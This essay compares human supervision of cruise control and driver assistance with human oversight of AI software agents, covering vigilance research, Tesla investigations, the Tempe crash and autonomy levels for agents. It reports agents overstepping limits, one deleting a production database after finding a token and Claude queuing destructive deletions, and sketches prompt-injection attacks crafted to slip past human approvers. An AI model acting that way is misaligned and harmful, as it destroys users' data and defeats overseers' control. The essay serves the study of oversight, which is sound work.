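Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers could skip monitoring because they had done so much beforehand. They gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check. This is a reasonable way to work, and for software it is probably better than watching a log. However, it relies on new code usually having no effect on the outside world until someone decides to use it, which gives a developer time to review it after the agent has finished. If an agent sends emails, reviewing them afterwards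 is too late to stop them.

Even this review was often incomplete. Some developers read every line, but others assumed the work was good if the plan was, or accepted code because it passed its tests. One shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He read every line and thought they "looked legit", but said he was not a good judge of the language.

The study included only 17 people, 12 of whom worked at the same technology company as the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were less capable and developers gave them shorter tasks. The researchers deliberately chose heavy users at well-funded firms, expecting that other people would find oversight harder. If they were right, real-time monitoring may be no more common among people who use agents to manage a mailbox and know less about what to look for.

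Neither study measured how much harm interruption prevents. Anthropic counted interruptions but did not know how many harmful actions began or how many of them users stopped before the damage was complete. Dhanorkar and colleagues recorded what developers said they did. Users with an interruption rate of 9% could be catching nearly every serious error or almost none. Anthropic's test with planted commands is discouraging, because most testers approved the commands even though the prompt waited for an answer, and someone watching a log has to spot a bad command as it scrolls past. To measure how much harm interruption prevents, researchers would have to start simulated harmful actions during real work and record how many people stopped them in time, much as road-safety researchers time how quickly drivers take back control of a car.

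## How well drivers supervise cruise control and driver assistance

Drivers have supervised automation since carmakers began selling cruise control in the late 1950s, much longer than owners have supervised software agents. Researchers have staged failures on test tracks, filmed drivers for weeks and studied insurance claims from most of the private cars in the United States. The results are some of the best evidence on premises 2 and 3, that a supervisor will notice trouble and will act in time.

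### What each system leaves to the driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The levels describe how the driver and the car divide the work. They don't rank the technology, as Tesla stresses in *Article 39*, its case for European approval of its driver assistance.

| System | SAE level | What the car does | What the driver does |
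|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cruise control | 0 | Holds a set speed | Steers, watches the road and brakes for everything |
| Adaptive cruise control | 1 | Holds a set speed, and slows to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead | Steers, watches the road and brakes when the car does not |
| Partial automation | 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road and the car, and takes over without being asked |
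| Conditional automation | 3 | Does all the driving under certain conditions | May look away, but must take over when the car asks |

Cars at Levels 4 and 5 do not need a driver to take over, although a Level 4 car can drive itself only under certain conditions. Ordinary cruise control counts as Level 0 because it does not respond to anything on the road.

A driver using ordinary cruise control still has to steer, and because a car drifts within seconds if nobody steers it, she has to keep looking ahead. This also lets her see when a lorry in front brakes. Adaptive cruise control does some of the braking but leaves the steering to her. With partial automation the car steers itself, so looking away usually has no immediate consequence. She now has to compare what the car is doing with what it should be doing, and act when they differ. This is less work on most days, but more in an emergency,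 because she has to spot the hazard and judge whether the car has detected it before she takes over.

At Level 2, the driver cannot wait for a warning. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for these systems, says that they may fail to recognise some conditions and that the driver is expected to be in control throughout. Level 3 cars give a warning, but they are rare. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* names only one system above Level 2 that US consumers can get, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which works on certain roads in California and Nevada.

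### A cruise control that might not switch off

In May 2018, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 4.8 million vehicles in the United States because a short circuit could prevent drivers from cancelling cruise control. If the fault occurred while the car was speeding up to climb a hill, the car might keep accelerating. This happened even though cruise control had seemed to satisfy premise 1, that a person can halt the system, better than almost any other machine.

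The company told drivers that they could still overpower the engine with the brakes or shift into neutral, and asked them not to use cruise control until a dealer had updated the software. It knew of one driver who had experienced the fault, in a rented Dodge Journey, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

This failure was very rare, and drivers had a good chance of surviving it because they had a second way to stop that did not depend on the faulty circuit. They would also have noticed the failure at once, without an alarm, because they would have felt the car keep pulling after they pressed "cancel".

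### Vigilance and the ironies of automation

The prediction that people will supervise automation badly goes back to the Second World War, when British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing signals. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a blank clock face. A pointer moved one step each second, and the observer had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps. This happened 12 times in each half-hour, or once in every 150 movements.

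Mackworth (1948) reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* that observers missed about 15% of a pointer's double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. The jumps were easy to see for anyone paying attention, so poor eyesight can't explain the decline. But observers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps at their worst, and watching a pointer is duller than watching a motorway. The experiment supports the claim that attention fades early, but it doesn't show that people are incapable of monitoring.

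In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial operators, argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then rely on people for whatever they could not automate. Designers also ask people to monitor the automated parts, though Mackworth's work suggests that nobody can watch attentively for much more than half an hour when little happens. An automatic alarm might help, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm failed. Operators who rarely control the process also lose practice, and they have to take over when conditions are abnormal.

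Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators seldom intervene. The main prediction for cars is therefore that the more reliable the automation, the worse people will monitor it. Bainbridge drew on industrial plants and aircraft, whose operators have far more training than motorists, so motorists might well do worse. Regulation 171 accepts her reasoning and warns that drivers are more likely to trust a better system and supervise it less.

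### How long drivers take to resume control

In a typical takeover experiment, a simulated car drives itself until an alert prompts the participant to take control, and researchers time the response. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 such studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 85 metres in that time.

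The slowest responses matter more for safety than the average. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to take over from the automation when nothing urgent was happening. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds when they had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and the car would have travelled about 800 metres in the slowest case. Some of the slow drivers were presumably taking their time. Zhang and colleagues found that people respond faster when the situation is urgent.

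Drivers can respond quickly to a warning and still drive badly. In *Take Over!* (2013), Gold and colleagues warned some simulator drivers of an obstacle five seconds ahead and others seven. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally drove worse and checked the lanes around them less.

All these times are measured from an alert. They apply much better to Level 3, where the car alerts the driver to take over, than to Level 2, where the driver may have to notice the problem unaided. They don't include the time taken to notice the problem, which is the step Bainbridge expected to go wrong.

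### Attention after a month of partial automation

To see how drivers behave as they get used to these systems, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 volunteers for about a month and filmed them. Ten had a Volvo with partial automation. By the end, these ten drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the automation as at the start. They were also 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

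In another IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month with Autopilot, the company's partial automation for highways. Over about 12,000 miles, they triggered 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. They learned to respond before the warnings escalated, usually by nudging the wheel, but they also spent more time on other activities. Half of the warnings came when a driver already had a hand on the wheel, because the car detected force on the wheel rather than touch.

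These groups are very small, and volunteers who know about the camera may behave better than usual. But the researchers could compare each person's first week with their last, so the change is hard to attribute to the kind of people who buy such cars. Bainbridge's argument predicts this pattern.

### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Drivers who pay less attention might still crash less if the car drives well enough to compensate. IIHS (2024) looked for this effect in Nissan and BMW cars, some with partial automation and others with only emergency features.

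An affiliated institute first compared insurance claims. For 2017–19 Nissan Rogues, claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8% lower with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which act only when a crash is imminent. Adding adaptive cruise control or partial automation brought no further benefit. For BMWs, such claims were 13% lower with the emergency features alone and 25% lower when adaptive cruise control was added, but partial automation again brought no statistically significant further reduction.

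Insurance claims include many low-speed scrapes in places where few people use partial automation, and these could hide a real benefit. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore examined police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022, counting only the types of crash that partial automation might prevent. Nissan Rogues with emergency features and adaptive cruise control had 54% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with neither. Rogues that also had partial automation had 62% fewer.

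Better headlights may explain this apparent advantage for partial automation. According to Nissan's marketing materials, Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have them. Cicchino found the same advantage on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use partial automation, and the differences were greatest in the dark.

Neither study recorded whether the system was on at the time of the crash, and the cars were five to 11 years old by 2024, so newer systems may do better. The results also don't show that partial automation is dangerous. Better lane-keeping and worse attention may roughly cancel out, but the studies can't separate the two effects. They do show that the safety benefits came mainly from features that leave the driver in control and step in when she fails. In partial automation, by contrast, the car does the routine work and the person is supposed to catch its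 mistakes.

### The Autopilot investigation and recall

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 after Teslas repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. In about half, it had too little data, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not relevant.

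NHTSA found that in 59 of the frontal crashes with enough detail to judge, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those, at least ten seconds before. Most drivers still braked or steered too late or not at all. Five seconds is nearly twice the average takeover time, so most of these crashes probably happened because the drivers weren't watching, not because they reacted slowly. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a permissive system with weak checks on drivers' attention, and linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes.

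Like reports of agent disasters, these findings reveal how supervision fails but not how often.

In December 2023, while the investigation was still open, Tesla recalled just over two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. It disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out a software update that made warnings more prominent and suspended driver assistance for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Cars that had received it were still crashing, and owners had to opt in to part of it and could easily reverse that choice. According to Reuters (2026), the inquiry was still open in May 2026.

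### The Tempe crash

At about 10 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running experimental software that Uber intended to eventually drive without human help. At the time, an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the software and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The software registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point to prevent needless hard braking, and during the pause the car neither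 braked hard nor warned anyone. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez grabbed the wheel just before the impact and braked after it.

Even an excellent supervisor could not have used that alarm, so Vasquez's only real chance of avoiding the crash was to notice Herzberg without it. Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. According to the NTSB, Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down, with a television talent show streaming on her phone. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to the show and was looking at work messages.

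The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had put two people in each test car until a few months before the crash, then removed one. Its cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the footage. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, so that the two systems would not interfere with each other. In Volvo's later simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the crash.

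Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Many people regard her as a moral crumple zone, which is only partly fair, because she could see the road and chose not to watch it. But Uber gave her a job that decades of vigilance research suggest people do badly, and it removed the colleague and disabled the automatic braking that might have compensated. Civil courts can divide blame more finely. In 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been reaching for his phone. Tesla has appealed the $243 million verdict.

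### Full Self-Driving in 2026

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is still Level 2, but it works on city streets as well as highways. It changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights while the driver supervises.

US regulators have widened their investigations of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 covering 2.88 million cars. The agency was examining 58 reports of traffic violations, including driving through red lights and changing into lanes of oncoming traffic. These involved 14 crashes and 23 injured people.

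A separate case concerns poor visibility, such as fog and sun glare. NHTSA (2026) upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that can precede a recall, covering an estimated 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The suspected defect is in the software that should detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. A Level 2 driver is not supposed to depend on such a warning, but people come to depend on an alarm that usually works, which is the failure Bainbridge asked about.

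Fatal crashes continued over the summer. On 19 June, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reported that the car was said to be using driver assistance. In July, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) showed that overriding the system does not always prevent a fatal crash. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two more cases, in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports.

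Defect investigators look for faults and do not compare crash rates, so nine crashes among 3.2 million cars don't show that FSD is more dangerous than an unaided driver. There is also some evidence that supervision can work. Former Tesla employees who labelled video for training the software told Reuters about clips in which FSD failed to recognise pedestrians on a crossing and the driver took over at the last second, which probably prevented harm. A handful of clips can't establish how often drivers intervene in time.

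### Driver-monitoring cameras

Driver assistance systems try to prevent inattention by monitoring the driver. Older systems sense force on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply while reading a text message. Newer ones use a camera to track the driver's head position and gaze, and infer whether she is looking at the road.

Cameras do better at catching people who look away. The American Automobile Association compared both kinds on a California motorway in 2022, with test drivers who deliberately took their hands off the wheel and looked down. The cars with cameras warned them about 50 seconds sooner on average. But a camera helps only if the carmaker designs the car to respond to what it detects. In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, IIHS rated 14 systems on their monitoring, warnings and related safeguards. One was acceptable, two were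 marginal and 11 were poor.

The 2024 text of UNECE Regulation 171 sets time limits for warning drivers who look away from the road. If a driver looks away while the car is moving faster than 10 km/h, the car must warn her within five seconds and escalate the warning within three more. It must tell her to take control within another five seconds. If she still does not respond, it must begin a safe stop within ten seconds of the first escalation. A driver could therefore look away for up to 18 seconds before the car begins to stop, in which time a car at 120 km/h would travel 600 metres. It could travel 167 metres before the first warning. This is far better than no monitoring, but a car can run a red light or reach a stopped lorry in much less time.

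Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 76 people supervised a very reliable automated car on a test track. After about half an hour, the car failed to avoid a stationary vehicle or a large rubbish bag. Twenty-one drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle, even though the researchers had told them about the system's limits and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel.

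Some participants may have felt safer on a test track than they would on a public road, and 28% is not a crash rate for ordinary driving. The result is still the most troubling in this research, because these drivers did everything a monitoring system can check. They saw the danger and apparently expected the car to deal with it. Regulation 171 states that monitoring systems cannot yet directly assess whether a driver is mentally disengaged. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, argues in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that monitoring reduces inattention but cannot remove it.

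### Manoeuvres the driver confirms and manoeuvres the car starts

Regulation 171 also governs who decides when the car changes lanes or turns. It distinguishes three arrangements:

- In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the driver gives the command without any prompt from the car.
- In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the car proposes a lane change, for example, and waits. If the driver does not confirm, the car must not begin.
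- In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car announces what it is going to do and then does it unless the driver intervenes. Where possible, it must give at least three seconds' notice.

A driver who must confirm a manoeuvre is in the loop in the strict sense, while one whose car initiates the manoeuvre itself is on the loop. Three seconds' notice is close to the average takeover time, though a driver who is already watching can stop a lane change with a small movement of the wheel. The regulation limits the steering force needed to do this to 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag.

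The regulation's original text left the specific rules for system-initiated manoeuvres blank. UNECE's *UN R171* (2024) records a proposal, since adopted, to allow these manoeuvres and to let cars skip requests to put hands on the wheel. Amendments to the regulation became binding on 26 September 2025, according to United Nations (2025). UNECE recorded that when a working group adopted a further draft, Norway objected that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring these systems too close to fully automated ones. The objection is a good one, because drivers find it harder to remember that they are still responsible as the car does more of the driving.

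As a safeguard, the regulation forbids the car from starting a manoeuvre while it is warning the driver to pay attention. Tesla asked European regulators to exempt FSD from this rule. In support, it reported that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds after a driver-monitoring warning. That is still nearly 13 million lane changes. Tesla also reported that more than 90% of drivers in its European test cars checked a mirror, window or screen before the car crossed the line. But those were engineering vehicles, and professional test drivers are probably more careful than customers.

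The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in 2026 after more than a year and a half of testing. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to take over immediately, and the system temporarily locks them out if they are persistently inattentive. RDW argues that strict monitoring makes FSD safer than other driver assistance systems.

Other governments were less satisfied. Boursorama's *La France va soutenir l'autorisation de la technologie d'aide à la conduite* reports that under pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla strengthened the monitoring and cut how far the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. It also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. France now intends to support approval when EU countries vote on 15 December 2026. A vote against would cancel the approvals the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already given.

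### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla argues that FSD's record answers most of these worries. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives Tesla's North American count as 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million miles. Tesla executives have claimed at various times that FSD is seven or ten times safer than human drivers.

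Reuters found that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag had deployed, but compared them with federal figures for all crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which are often milder. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, used airbag crashes on both sides, the tenfold advantage shrank to about threefold. Tesla's later claim of a sevenfold advantage uses the same mismatched comparison, so a similar correction would reduce it to a little over twofold.

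Benedetti did not accept even the threefold figure as a measure of safety, because other problems remain. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars of every make have better safety features. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) also objected that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD puts a car in a dangerous position and the driver takes over but crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. A severe crash may also destroy the equipment that would have reported it.

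The safety researcher Koopman dismissed Tesla's Full Self-Driving safety figures as "marketing puffery" in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. Reuters reported in *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) that Tesla nevertheless presented them to Swedish and Dutch officials while seeking approval.

Tesla's evidence for Europe is considerably better. It compares FSD with Teslas that people drive manually with active safety features, which removes most of the difference in age and equipment, and it separates types of road. FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions. Tesla admits that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that drivers may choose to use FSD when conditions are easier. It also reports 99% fewer minor collisions during highway lane changes, a difference so large that it suggests the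 software was not the only cause. Tesla has since added data from about 70,000 customers in five European countries, as EVwire reports, but those customers also chose when to use FSD.

Even a perfect comparison would measure the driver and the software together. If FSD has fewer crashes, the software may be driving well or drivers may be correcting its mistakes, and the crash rate alone can't be used to determine which. Tesla itself lists the driver's ability to take over as one reason its system is safe. So it is odd that its chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders in November 2025 that the company was almost comfortable letting people text while the car drove. A low crash rate among drivers who must watch the road is poor evidence of what would happen if they stopped watching.

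Outsiders could judge the driver's contribution only if they knew how often drivers intervene and what would have happened if they had not. Tesla has at least some of this information. Former employees told Reuters that two large screens in its Utah office showed the miles between interventions, and one former employee said the number went up and down "like the stock market".

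## Where the comparison between driving and software agents holds

Both defenders and critics of human supervision of software agents use driving as an analogy. Defenders compare an agent to cruise control, which acts by itself but which the driver can cancel at once. They argue that an agent with an off switch is under control, just as the car is.

A more careful version of the argument divides the work between people and machines by task. The National Academies' *Ensuring human control over AI infused systems* (2022) has the driver choose the speed and cruise control maintain it, but calls for full human control around emergency vehicles, where the driver may have to follow hand signals from police. Stanford HAI reported in 2022 that its associate director, Russ Altman, preferred a car that gives the driver a lot of help to one that drives itself. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under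 control doesn't seem very hard* proposes a similar division for software agents, in which they would do routine tasks while people supervise and make the strategic decisions. It also quotes two AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who object that competition may force organisations to cut back on expensive human checks.

Critics think an agent with many plugins is closer to partial driving automation, where the driver is present but often not paying attention. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that people who get used to agents start to assume the agents are handling the approvals. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) puts ordinary autocomplete, which suggests the next few words of code, at the level of cruise control, and tools that write whole blocks of code at the level of partial automation. If that is right, an agent that also runs the code is well beyond cruise control.

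### Nine points of comparison

The last column of the table shows whose view of agents each point supports.

| Point | Car with cruise control or partial automation | Agent with plugins | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | Speed, or speed and steering | Whatever its plugins allow | Critics |
| Visibility of errors | The driver sees the road and feels the car move | A harmful call can look routine | Critics |
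| Time available | Usually seconds | None after some calls, unlimited before a call that waits | Defenders if there is an approval gate, otherwise critics |
| Independence of the override | The brakes do not depend on cruise control | A stop message may have to pass through the model | Critics, unless the owner has a separate switch |
| Safe state | Stopping in traffic can be dangerous | Waiting before an action is usually harmless | Defenders |
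| Reversibility | Nobody can undo a crash | Users can undo many edits, but not a leak | Defenders, for most actions |
| Training | A driving licence | Usually none | Critics |
| Systems per supervisor | One | Often several | Critics |
| Hostile interference | Rare | Anyone whose text reaches the agent can try | Critics |

The range of actions matters because a supervisor has to know what a mistake looks like. With cruise control, the driver only has to judge whether the speed is right. *Nervous About ChatGPT?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023) describes a Microsoft plan to compile millions of APIs that language models could use for jobs as different as ordering a pizza and solving physics equations. Nobody can recognise errors in all of them. Cars with driving automation also have an operational design domain, the set of conditions they are built for. The standard's definition, quoted in *An Ontological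 AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (2020), includes geography, time of day and type of road. A general-purpose agent seldom has such a boundary, although its owner can create one, for example by connecting it only to a calendar.

Errors are also harder to see with software agents. A driver notices when the car drifts, but an email to the wrong Maria looks much like an email to the right one. Software does have the advantage that it can display the whole email before sending it. Past performance is an imperfect guide in both cases. IEEE Spectrum notes that a change in the sun's angle may alter how a self-driving car handles a familiar road, just as reordering the words of a prompt changes a language model's reply.

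How long the person has to act depends on the design. They may be unable to act in time once a call is running, but a call held at an approval gate can wait overnight. Design also partly determines whether the override is independent of the system it is meant to stop. Fiat Chrysler's drivers could still brake when the cancel button failed, whereas Summer Yue's messages from her phone went to the software she was trying to stop. An owner who can revoke the agent's access at the mail provider has something much closer to a brake pedal, though few owners are likely to have practised using it.

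The clearest advantage software agents have over cars is that they can usually reach a safe state by waiting. A car at 70 mph can't simply stop where it is, and even pulling over can go wrong. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) describes a 2023 accident in San Francisco in which another car hit a pedestrian and she landed under a driverless Cruise taxi. Instead of stopping, the taxi pulled over to the kerb, dragging her 20 feet. An agent that has drafted an email can usually leave it unsent for as long as necessary. But waiting may itself do damage if an agent is halfway through moving customer records or is holding risky investments.

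Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet observe in *Relational Archetypes* (2026) that designers make autonomous cars cautious because the cars cannot fully capture the complexity around them. Caution is easier for an agent, and developers could take more advantage of this than they do, but something has to trigger the pause. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that could send email and run commands, found that the agents could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner, which it describes as a missing "self-model". This is another reason to have ordinary software hold certain kinds of call.

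Mistakes are also easier to reverse in software than in driving. A user can restore an archived message or an earlier version of a document if someone notices the mistake while the old version still exists. A misfiled message also does far less harm than a crash. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, distinguish simulated environments, which people can often reset, from physical ones, where changes persist. They add a middle category in which an agent affects the world only through human intermediaries. An agent that sends payments does not fit well into any of the three, because it does not act physically or need an intermediary, yet its effects may be permanent.

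A driving licence mainly shows that someone can drive, not that they can supervise a self-driving car, so it gives cars only a modest advantage over agents. Still, most agent owners have no equivalent. According to Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires government authorisation before a self-driving vehicle can be used on the road, and agents have no comparable regime. Users therefore have to judge whether an agent is safe enough, often from little more than the developer's description.

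A driver supervises one car, but a programmer may run several agents at once. Vorwerck (2026) writes in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or many run in parallel. If a programmer divides an hour evenly among ten agents, each one works unwatched for 54 minutes.

The comparison with driving is weakest for hostile interference. Fog and parked lorries are dangerous, but they do not adapt to a car's weaknesses. An attacker can try a hundred versions of a prompt injection on a copy of the victim's agent and use the one that works. The attacker can also choose wording that will look harmless to the person approving the resulting action. A good record in ordinary use is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for a car.

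More rows of the table support the critics, but the rows are not equally important. When software can wait safely, the supervisor has time to see an error before it does harm, and nothing has to be undone. A car that proposes a lane change can also wait for the driver's answer, but it has to keep driving in the meantime. So the defenders are right that agents have an advantage. However, that advantage is an argument for approval gates, while their comparison with cruise control was meant to show that being able to cancel is enough.

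### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

Several researchers have tried to define levels of autonomy for agents, like the SAE levels for cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and names each of its five levels after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided | Control the agent must offer | Example |
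|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and the agent helps on request | The user invokes or approves each action | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Either can hand control to the other | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only when stuck or before consequential actions | Approval requests, on conditions the user can set | Devin |
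| L5 | Observer | The agent plans and does everything | An emergency off switch | The AI Scientist |

Feng and colleagues borrow indirectly from the driving levels. They build on *Levels of AGI*, a framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and others. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts Feng's levels, describes the Morris framework as analogous to SAE's driving levels and traces such scales back to a ten-level one for the remote control of undersea equipment. In both the agent levels and the driving levels, work passes from person to machine as the level rises.

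Feng and colleagues also change the driving scale substantially by treating an agent's level as a design decision that developers can make separately from its capability. A car, by contrast, needs considerable technical ability to reach SAE Level 4. Separating level from capability usefully corrects the idea that better models must have less supervision. The paper illustrates this with the same model, tools and request at different levels. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At L1, the user looks for reports and the agent summarises them. At L4, the agent picks the data itself and asks only for things like a password or approval of the report's format. At L5, it delivers a finished report.

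Partial driving automation has no exact counterpart among the five levels of agent autonomy. The driver can take control at any moment, like an L2 collaborator, but the car does not wait for approval. The driver must also keep watching, whereas an L5 observer may read the logs but does not have to. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the SAE levels more directly. Their "partial autonomy" level requires the person to stay engaged and ready to take over, which takes the kind of sustained attention that drivers have trouble giving.

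Feng's levels are a stronger objection to the cruise-control argument. The off switch is the required control at L5, the level with the least human involvement, where the user can neither give input nor change the agent's course. Users can also pause agents at lower levels, but they have other means of control there. If a company's only assurance is that a person can always stop its agent, it has described L5.

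Levels of autonomy could also help to decide who is liable when something goes wrong. Under the British Act, the person in charge of a self-driving car is not criminally liable for the way it drives. Interface would similarly move liability from users towards developers as agents become more autonomous. It sensibly warns that users who bear no liability may deploy very autonomous agents carelessly, so both users and developers should bear some.

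### A calendar assistant, a shopping agent and a coding agent

The comparison with cruise control is fair for a calendar assistant that can rearrange its owner's appointments without asking but can do nothing else. An owner who looks at the calendar every day can fairly easily spot a mistake and move the meeting back, even though the assistant is an L5 agent. Feng and colleagues allow for such cases by separating autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

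The comparison becomes less fair if the assistant can also invite guests. A stranger could use a prompt injection in an invitation to get the assistant to add him to a confidential meeting. The assistant would still be at L5, and its owner could still remove the stranger, but by then he might have read the agenda.

A shopping agent is harder to assign to one level. The AI Agent Index, a database of agent products, rates OpenAI's ChatGPT agent at L2 to L4. The user can take over the browser and hand it back, which is L2. The agent can ask for feedback, which is L3, but sometimes carries on without an answer, which is L4. The user also has to take part in steps such as checkout. A buyer would learn very little from a single rating for the whole product, and the level at payment matters far more than the average.

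A user approving a purchase at checkout knows what they wanted and can usually wait without danger, although the item may sell out. Their role is closer to that of a driver confirming a proposed lane change than one using cruise control. But this approval protects only the purchase. A dishonest seller could plant text on a product page that gets the agent to type the user's address into a form long before checkout.

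A coding agent's autonomy level can stay the same while the danger it poses changes greatly. Feng and colleagues accept that L5 may be justified in a closed environment where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. A developer can replace a test copy of a database if the agent ruins it, but the same agent with access to the production database can erase every customer's records. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel deal with this better because they rate an agent's autonomy separately from its efficacy, which combines how much it can change with how consequential the environment is.

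The intended level may also differ from the actual one. PocketOS's agent had a rule against destructive commands, so its user was nominally an approver. When it found a token and deleted the database without asking, he was at best an observer. Something similar nearly happened at Anthropic, where Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running software and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. Cruise control and partial automation aren't good models for such cases, because one wrong command can do so much damage so quickly.

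Feng and colleagues propose a test for an agent's actual level. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. Otherwise, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. An agent that has to wait for approval would rightly fail the unaided round. But the test measures how much help an agent needs to finish its work, which may be much less than it needs to avoid doing harm. For example, a coding agent that completes 999 of 1,000 tasks alone could count as L5 even if it deletes a database during the other task.

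They also suggest that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. This would partly provide the prior authorisation that cars have and agents lack. Each certificate would cover a particular set of tools and a particular environment, and the developer would have to renew it when either changed. That is the right rule, but it suits a company's fixed product better than a personal agent whose owner connects a new app every week.

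### Whether automated approval resembles self-driving

In a recent version of the driving comparison, the machine replaces the supervisor. Hightower (2026) writes in *Claude Code* that many drivers believe they are safer than full self-driving when the data show the opposite. He thinks programmers are making the same mistake about auto mode, where Anthropic's classifier, rather than the user, reviews commands.

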